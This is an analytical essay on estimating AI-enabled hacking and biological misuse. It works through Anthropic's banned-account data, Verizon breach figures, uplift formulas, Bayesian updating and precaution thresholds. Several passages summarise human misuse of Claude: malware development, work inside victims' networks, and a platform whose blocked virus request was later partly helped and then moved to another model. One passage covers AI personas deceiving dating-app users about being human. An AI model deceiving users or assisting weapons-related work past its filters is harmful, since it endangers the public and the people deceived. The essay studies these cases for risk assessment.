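Two larger collections are available for hacking. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 data breaches. The table shows some figures from these three sources.

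| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Accounts that used AI to move through a victim's network | 832 banned accounts | Guru and colleagues |
| 0.7% | Recorded uses of AI for the same purpose | 13,873 recorded uses of AI in hacking | Guru and colleagues |
| 16% | Breaches that began with phishing | About 20,000 breaches, leaving out staff errors and misuse | Verizon |
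| 2.2% | People who said someone had made intimate AI images of them without consent | Over 16,000 people surveyed in 10 countries | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| About 1% | Posts and other items classed as AI-generated | Social media content flagged as misleading | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

The 2.2% comes closest to a prevalence figure, because the researchers asked a defined group of people instead of waiting for reports, but it misses victims who don't know that such images exist. The first two rows describe the same 54 accounts, and the figure falls by a factor of nine only because the denominator changes from accounts to recorded uses.

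*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the harms in the OECD's incident monitor up to August 2026 as shares of all harm labels. An incident with three labels counts three times, so the percentages aren't shares of incidents, let alone of attacks or users.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail about what each had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques, which gave the 13,873 observations.

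Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

GTG-1002 used Claude for lateral movement, but the count suggests that few other AI-assisted hackers did. Someone who had read only about GTG-1002's campaign might assume that most do. The count doesn't show how many hackers move through networks at all, because the other 778 may have done that part by hand.

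The 832 accounts aren't a random sample of banned accounts, so the 6.5% is more uncertain than the margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points that a random sample would give. The sample probably over-represents people who did a lot with Claude, because an account that Anthropic bans after one suspicious request leaves little to analyse. The 6.5% is therefore probably too high for banned accounts in general. Including attackers whom Anthropic never caught could raise or lower the figure.

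The most striking result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For example, suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk attackers in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk attackers, so 33% of those it catches are medium risk. In the second half, it gets better at detecting medium-risk attackers and catches 250 of them, along with another 200 low-risk ones. The share rises to 56%, although the mix of attackers hasn't changed.

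Guru and colleagues cite the growing use of Claude for work inside networks as evidence of a real change. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, for example, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same banned accounts, so both the risk scores and the searches would also have risen if Anthropic had become better at spotting people who were already inside a network.

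Guru and colleagues also conclude that more people are using AI for hacking, but a larger share of risky accounts doesn't establish that. They would need the total number of banned accounts in each half-year and some measure of how hard Anthropic was looking for misuse.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports on skill, which was the weak point in the cases of the ransomware seller and the extortionist. The least skilled people in the data used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may be right, but the gap is weak evidence about what beginners can achieve, because a beginner can try 16 techniques with Claude's help and still fail at the attack.

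### What Verizon's breaches add

The Verizon report's main analysis of how attackers use AI is based on Anthropic's data, covering 793 of Anthropic's banned users from March 2025 to February 2026, so it is not a second, independent source on AI misuse. The report's incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025 and come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms.

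Anthropic's own study covers almost the same period as Verizon's report, and Anthropic says it published some of the results in that report first. Both teams almost certainly looked at many of the same accounts. So when Verizon finds that the median attacker used AI for 15 techniques and Guru and colleagues find 16, the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first.

Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers were rated high or critical risk. If both reports used the same risk bands, nearly all the accounts at "medium risk or higher" were medium, and the rise from 33% to 56% mostly reflects a shift from low to medium.

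Breaches provide separate evidence of how AI affects phishing. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network in Anthropic's data. Yet the share of breaches that start with phishing stayed at 16% and has barely changed in several years, when it might be expected to grow if AI had made phishing much more effective. Verizon cautiously suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

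A flat share is fairly weak evidence for this. If phishing caused 160 of 1,000 breaches one year and 320 of 2,000 the next, its share would be 16% both times. Verizon's total grew, but partly because it added contributors and collected more data in bulk, so the raw counts don't show whether phishing increased either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it very likely that AI had contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes. That judgment and Verizon's flat share could both be right, since Verizon leaves out frauds against individuals.

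Verizon also reports that the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links this to "an AI world", but the 31% includes breaches where the attacker used no AI, so it is not a measure of AI misuse. The press release also notes that the data are from 2025, before the latest models.

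Dividing the 832 accounts by the 22,000 breaches doesn't give a meaningful estimate of how many breaches involve AI. Many of the account holders may never have breached anyone, one account holder can be behind many breaches, and the 832 accounts don't include people who used other companies' models.

Verizon doesn't claim that its findings are "representative of all data breaches in all organizations at all times". Its margin of error for breaches is at most 0.9 percentage points, but that includes only random sampling error, not error from missing breaches that no contributor saw or from counting too many ransomware attacks, which Verizon thinks may be overrepresented because samples are so easy to find.

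### Multiplying cases by counts

A case is better evidence about uplift, and counts are better evidence about frequency. A simple formula brings them together:

extra victims = campaigns × share run by AI × (uplift − 1) × victims per campaign

"Victims per campaign" is the number of victims an attacker would have had without AI. Uplift multiplies that number, so an uplift of 2 means the same attacker has twice as many victims with AI.

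Suppose there are 1,000 hacking campaigns a year, AI runs 2% of them, and each would have 5 victims without AI. If AI multiplies the number of victims per campaign by 1.5 (the uplift), it adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 50 victims a year. If an analyst then reads a thorough published account of one campaign and concludes that the uplift is 2, the estimate doubles to 100.

That is a large change for one case to make, but the 2% is a guess. If it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure is 10 victims or 1,000. Suppose the analyst's plausible range for "uplift − 1" is twofold, from 0.5 to 1, and the range for the share is a hundredfold, from 0.2% to 20%. If the two errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 105-fold for the total. A case study that removed all doubt about uplift would narrow this only to 100-fold, while a survey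 that narrowed the share to a twofold range would narrow the total to less than threefold.

A case matters much more when the analyst had expected almost no uplift. At an uplift of 1.05, AI adds 5 victims a year. Raising the uplift to 1.5 multiplies that number by ten, the same effect as a tenfold error in the share.

The formula also gives the wrong total if the case isn't typical of the campaigns in the count. Suppose the published case really had an uplift of 2, but only a tenth of AI-run campaigns are like it and the rest have an uplift of 1.1. The average uplift is then 1.19, and AI adds 19 victims a year instead of 100. Since publishers tend to pick their most impressive cases, this error will usually make the total too high.

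The share and the uplift must also refer to the same kind of AI use. An uplift estimated from a campaign like GTG-1002, where an AI agent did much of the hacking, should be multiplied by the share of campaigns that AI agents run. Multiplying it by the share of attackers who ever ask a chatbot for help with malware would give a far larger, meaningless number.

### Updating one model with both

The formula uses cases and counts for separate parts of the threat model, but each can also be evidence about the other part. Humphreys and Jacobs therefore use a single causal model for both, with unknowns such as the share of attackers who are unskilled. Researchers update these unknowns by Bayes' rule, using both counts across many attacks and details of a few of them. The updated model then helps them judge each individual attack better.

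The earlier example from *Case Selection*, relabelled for AI attacks, shows how much one case can contribute. In it, AI lowers skilled attackers' success rate from 100% to 50% and raises unskilled attackers' rate from 0% to 90%. This time, the researcher thinks it equally likely that one-third or two-thirds of attackers are unskilled.

The effect of giving everyone AI depends heavily on what share of them are unskilled. It would lower the average success rate by about 3 percentage points if one-third are unskilled, but raise it by 43 points if two-thirds are.

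The researcher now investigates one successful AI attack and finds that the attacker was unskilled. This shows whether AI made the difference in that attack, but it raises the probability that two-thirds of all attackers are unskilled only from 50% to 62%. Unskilled attackers would carry out 78% of successful AI attacks if they make up two-thirds of all attackers and 47% if they make up one-third, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. If the attacker had been skilled, the probability would have fallen to 29%.

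More cases would help if the researcher picked them at random from all successful AI attacks. If eight out of ten attackers in that sample were unskilled, the probability would rise to about 90%. The same result would be much weaker evidence if the researcher had looked only at attackers who seemed unskilled from the start.

Counts of attacks can show what share of attackers are unskilled without anyone investigating individual attackers. In this model, attacks without AI succeed 67% of the time if one-third of attackers are unskilled and 33% of the time if two-thirds are. A complete count of a hundred such attacks, including the failures, would almost certainly show which share is right. In reality, nobody counts the failures, and the model's success rates would be uncertain too.

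Humphreys and Jacobs also give an example in which the best way to learn about one case is to investigate another, because both inform the same model. But doing so lowered their measure of uncertainty only slightly, from 0.190 to 0.188. They attribute the small gain to having only two cases and no strong prior beliefs about how the causes worked.

### Borrowing strength from other cases

An analyst who has several estimates of uplift needs to decide how much a new one should count. Treating the new case as typical throws away the earlier ones, while simply averaging them all ignores real differences between attacks. Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each case's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the evidence for that case is poor:

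pooled estimate = w × the case's own estimate + (1 − w) × the average

w = variance between cases / (variance between cases + error variance of the case's own estimate)

Suppose nine earlier cases have an average estimated uplift of 1.4, and a tenth has an estimated uplift of 2.4. True uplift varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without AI. The average of all ten estimates is 1.5. The weight w on the new case's own estimate is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2, so the best estimate of its true uplift is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.68.

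An analyst predicting other campaigns should use the average. With the figures from the formula above, the new report raises the estimate of extra victims from 40 to 50 a year. Treating the reported case as typical would have raised it to 140.

The new case gets more weight when the evidence about it is better. If its error had a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because investigators had good records of the attacker's work before AI, the estimate for that case would be about 2.3. The average would rise to 1.7, and the number of extra victims to about 71.

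Pooling can't correct for selection, however. If all ten cases became public because they were dramatic, the method gives a good estimate of the average uplift in dramatic cases, and adding more such cases only makes that estimate more precise.

### How full risk models do it

Murray, Barrett and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks use a similar principle in much more detail. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), divides risk modeling into building scenarios, which trace the path from a hazard to a harm, and quantifying them. Individual cases are most useful for building the scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes the approach as one of two that have emerged so far.

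For the baseline without AI, Murray and colleagues used published statistics where possible and otherwise generalised from particular cases. They then estimated how each quantity would change as AI models got better at two sets of hacking tests. Human experts made these estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and a language model prompted to play five different security experts made them for all nine.

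Some threat models estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the one before. An analyst can use a single case to update one of those chances. If an attack has four steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds 6.25% of the time. Suppose an incident report persuades the analyst that AI raises one of those chances to 75%. The attack would then succeed 9.4% of the time, which is an uplift of 1.5 times. The analyst's estimates for the other three steps and for the number of attackers would stay the same.

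These models have no equivalent of the 2% in the formula above. They compare a world with negligible AI use to one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Under that assumption, the earlier illustration, with an uplift of 2, would give 5,000 extra victims instead of 100. Estimating the present damage therefore also requires an estimate of how many attackers actually use AI in this way.

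In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage. None of the four main quantities (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage per success) was the main cause in every scenario, and fixing any one of them would have left much of the uncertainty in place. The uncertainty was more evenly spread than in the illustration, where the share run by AI accounted for nearly all of it. But the scenarios lead to a similar view of single cases, because a report that settles one quantity still leaves the other three uncertain.

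The estimators also disagreed by more than most single cases could resolve. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to missing data, since attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes.

### Estimating the cases on no list

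Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same method can estimate how many incidents are missing from the record, with two lists of incidents in place of the two catches:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

Suppose list A has 80 cases, list B has 60, and 20 are on both. List B includes a quarter of list A's cases. If it also includes a quarter of the cases not on list A, its 60 cases are a quarter of the total, so the total is 240. The two lists together contain 120 different cases, so another 120 are on neither.

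This requires every case to have the same chance of getting onto a list, and being on one list must not make a case more likely to be on the other. Incident reports break both rules. A dramatic case such as GTG-1002 will be on almost any list, while a quiet one may fail to get through any of the five filters between an incident and a public database. Here is how the same 80, 60 and 20 could arise:

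| Kind of case | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Quiet | 600 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 625 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The true total is 625, not 240. Most of the overlap consists of dramatic cases, which makes both lists look far more complete than they are. An analyst who noticed this could apply the formula separately to dramatic cases and to the rest, and get 25 and 600. But the estimate of 600 depends on four cases that appear on both lists. With two it would have been 1,200, and with six it would have been 400.

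Lists that copy from each other also make the estimated total too low, because the copied cases add to the overlap. This is a problem for databases that collect the same news stories. If one list mostly covers ransomware and the other espionage, they will share few cases however complete each one is, and the formula will give too high a total. The estimate will also be too high if analysts don't notice that two reports with different names describe the same attack.

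No version of the method can count attacks that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as those that nobody detected. The estimate also depends on accurate matching, and outsiders can't match the two large collections on hacking because Guru and colleagues anonymised their accounts and Verizon's contributors leave out anything that would identify a victim. Someone with access to both sets of original records would have to check which of Anthropic's banned accounts were behind which of Verizon's breaches.

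## Can one incident justify action even if it changes the probabilities little?

Many estimates in a threat model are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but a company may have to decide whether to restrict a model before anyone knows how often people misuse it. That decision depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and the drawbacks of restricting the model. Even a small change in probability can therefore reverse the decision, though a large one won't always do so.

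### The decision threshold

A precaution is worth taking when:

probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss averted > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution costs €1 million a year and would halve a loss of €150 million. It is worth taking if the yearly probability of the loss is above 1 / (150 × 0.5), or about 1.3%. An incident that raises the probability from 1% to 2% would therefore change the decision, but one that raises it from 20% to 40% would not, because at 20% the precaution was already worth 15 times its cost.

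The second incident is actually the stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 against 2.0 for the first. How strong an incident has to be depends on where the reader starts:

likelihood ratio needed = odds at the threshold / prior odds

A reader who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.34 (1.3 decibels) to justify acting, while one who starts at 0.01% needs about 135. One incident can therefore justify action while barely changing the probability, but only for someone whose estimate was already just below the threshold for acting. Someone who starts at 20% should have acted before the incident, even if the incident is what prompts them to act.

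An incident can also change quantities in the rule other than the probability. If it shows that the precaution would avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 1.3% to 6.7%. A reader who puts the probability at 2% would then do better to spend the money on something else, although the danger is no smaller.

### Five cases from biology

The rule matters most where incidents are few and the possible loss is enormous. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The company believed it was the first in its industry to publish such evidence.

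| Who used Claude | What happened |
|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to alter a virus; Claude later helped edit material from the project |
| A researcher studying bird flu | Anthropic's weakest models helped for weeks with planning and data analysis |
| A reseller's customer, applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
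| A state-supported researcher studying venoms | Claude helped with software for designing new molecules, with medicines as the stated goal |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Claude helped with the research and with progress reports that were vague on purpose |

Anthropic thought the cases showed that state-linked researchers were using Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, nor did it think the cases showed that a biological attack using Claude was close. It judged Claude's help in the bird flu case to be limited and mostly clerical. Jacob Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity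 linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who made that complaint.

Even if the accounts are entirely accurate, the cases are weak evidence that anyone is preparing an attack. The scientists concealed where they were, but they would have had to do that even to work on a vaccine, because Anthropic doesn't serve their countries. The military institute in the first case and the vague reports in the last are somewhat better evidence, though armies also study diseases to defend against them.

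In an invented example of the rule, a company puts the yearly chance of a biological disaster involving its model at 0.1%, and the five cases raise this to 0.15%. Checking users' identities would cost €20 million a year and avert a tenth of the expected loss. If the disaster would cost €100 billion, the threshold is 0.2% and the checks still aren't worth it. If it would cost €1 trillion, the threshold is 0.02% and the checks were already worth it before the cases. The cases change the decision only if the disaster would cost between about €133 billion and €200 billion, and nobody can estimate the cost that precisely. A huge possible loss is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't mean that every new incident should change the decision.

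The cases are more useful as evidence about which precautions work. Anthropic had already put stronger safeguards on its recent models because its tests could no longer show that the models were too weak to help with dangerous research. The filter blocked the first grant application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. But it let most of the venom and toxin work through, because Anthropic built it to keep beginners away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it also needs to know who its users are. That conclusion depends on what the filter let through, so it would follow even if the chance of an attack hadn't changed.

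However, checks by one company may prevent less harm than they seem to. The platform in the first case began using another company's model for requests that Claude refused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study which found that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that most of those were fully open source.

### One more scam

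The same Anthropic report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

This is much clearer evidence of harm than anything in the biology cases, yet it should change few general decisions, because nobody doubts that people use AI for romance scams. Suppose a payments company thinks such scams reach 200,000 of its customers a year, and a warning system would pay for itself at 50,000. Raising the estimate to 225,000 wouldn't change the decision to build the system. A case in which AI let scammers take ten times as much from each victim might justify a more expensive one.

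The case did justify action against the studio itself. Anthropic banned its accounts and passed details to Apple and Google, and neither step required a view on how common such scams are.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Evidence on biological weapons is especially slow to arrive. Directly testing whether AI helps people make them could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often test harmless substitute tasks.

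*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting leads people to neglect some risks, particularly those without precedent. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if one launch in 20 failed, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 63%.

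Others worry more about acting too soon. In a 2024 statement published by Stanford RegLab, scholars warned that passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks may do more harm than good. Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that precautions create hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything at once. A filter that blocks dangerous virus research may also block work on a vaccine.

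California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence, but he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted.

Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, while Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using the GTG-1002 case to get competitors regulated. Neither accusation shows whether a particular precaution is worth taking.

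Rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents, have broader support. Casper and colleagues want these rules adopted first. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, also want policy to help generate evidence, although several of them had earlier written an article that Casper and colleagues criticised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) make similar recommendations.

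The threshold rule helps explain why. If a reporting requirement cost a tenth as much as the precaution in the first example and averted the same share of the loss, its threshold would be 0.13% instead of 1.3%. If it averted only a fifth as much, the threshold would still be only 0.67%. A weak incident can therefore justify a reporting rule without justifying a ban. A rule that is hard to repeal should count as more expensive, because people may keep paying for it after it proves to be a mistake.

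### How one case can take over

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how beliefs formed this way can spread through a society. After a striking event, some people express alarm. Others repeat it because they assume the first group knows something, and still others go along to avoid disapproval. Each repetition makes the danger easier to think of and so more believable.

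People in a cascade count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a report has a likelihood ratio of 2, which should raise a reader's probability from 1% to 2%. If the reader also hears five retellings and gives each a ratio of 2, the probability reaches 39%. The reader may then support precautions far more burdensome than the risk justifies.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and the government tightened airport security within days. Investigators later blamed an explosion in a fuel tank.

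Kuran and Sunstein think some cascades are useful, because activists who publicise a striking case can get attention for a problem that people have neglected for years. To limit the harmful ones, they propose more protection for officials from public pressure, cost-benefit analysis, and a public database of scientific information about risks. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) note that the availability heuristic can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether they can recall a relevant event. People have hardly any biological attacks using AI to recall, so they may underestimate the danger until a first case occurs and then overestimate it.

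### Events as signals

A strong reaction to a small event can be reasonable. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that some accidents matter mostly as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand railways, while a minor nuclear reactor accident can have immense consequences if people see it as a sign of worse accidents to come.

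One incident can justify action when it changes the estimate of a larger loss. Suppose an accident causes damage of 1, and analysts had put the yearly chance of a disaster causing a loss of 1,000 at 0.2%. If they had little experience with the technology, the accident might triple that estimate to 0.6%. The expected yearly loss would then rise from 2 to 6, so the accident would matter more as evidence of a larger risk than for the damage it did. If the estimate rested on a long record, the accident might raise it only to 0.21%, which would add 0.1 to the expected yearly loss.

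The small event must also have something in common with the feared disaster. A beginner using AI to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure would be a signal about biological attacks, even if nobody was hurt. The dating apps also ran on Claude, but they aren't a signal about biological attacks.

The incidents Slovic calls signals can be expensive even when they are misleading, because a frightened public may demand new laws or stop buying a product. A company might sensibly spend money to prevent that, but it shouldn't raise its estimate of the danger just because other people are afraid.

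### Paying to find out more

Investigating also uses resources, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. Suppose an analyst is considering the precaution that costs 1 and halves a loss of 150. The analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly probability of the loss is 0.25% and a 20% chance that it is 4%. The average is 1%, which is below the threshold, so without more information the analyst should not take the precaution.

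A perfect investigation would have a 20% chance of finding that the figure is 4%. The precaution would then save 3 and cost 1, a gain of 2, so the investigation is worth up to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, it would be worth up to 0.19. At 60% accuracy it would be worth nothing, because even an alarming result would raise the average only to 1.27%, just below the threshold.

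Now suppose an incident raises the chance that the 4% figure is correct from 20% to 47%, which raises the average to 2%. The analyst should take the precaution at once, but a perfect investigation is still worth up to 0.43, because there is a 53% chance that it would show the precaution to be unnecessary. The analyst can often do both, which protects people while the investigation runs.

Anthropic investigated the first biology case even though its filter had blocked every request in the original exchange. The investigation led to the platform behind the requests and its other customers. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, so the bans achieved little by themselves, but the other companies now had information they could act on.

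### Deciding in advance

It is easier to judge fairly what an incident would show before it happens, when there is no frightening story to react to and no favourite theory to rescue. Several AI companies already make "if-then" commitments, which say what safeguards they will add if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The earlier article by Bommasani and others proposed something broader for governments, a "blueprint" that matches possible events, including "specific demonstrated harms", to responses. Casper and colleagues found its proposals "unworkably vague", and a useful list does have to be specific. Here is an invented one for a company that offers an AI model to biologists:

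| Part of the threat model | Incident that would change it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Court evidence that someone with no scientific training made a serious attempt using AI | Extend identity checks to all users who ask about restricted subjects |
| Route | A dangerous project that the filter let through | Add a second safeguard for that kind of work |
| Uplift | Records of a group failing without AI and then succeeding with it | Withdraw the ability that made the difference |
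| Frequency | Twice as many worrying projects in a search of the same size | Double the number of investigators |
| Damage | A near miss that could have harmed far more people than the model assumed | Recalculate the threshold for every precaution |

By this list, Anthropic's five cases would change the route, because the filter let through work with possible military uses. They would not change the actor, since the users were working scientists, or the uplift, since nobody has shown what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. The 30-day search gives a starting count for frequency, but a change would require a second search done the same way.

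No list of triggers will cover every incident, so a sensible default for an unexpected one is to investigate it before changing the threat model. The list also needs a review date, because a trigger written for one generation of AI may be useless for the next. For the worst harms, such as a biological attack, the triggers have to be near misses and failed attempts, because waiting for a successful attack would mean acting only after people had been harmed.
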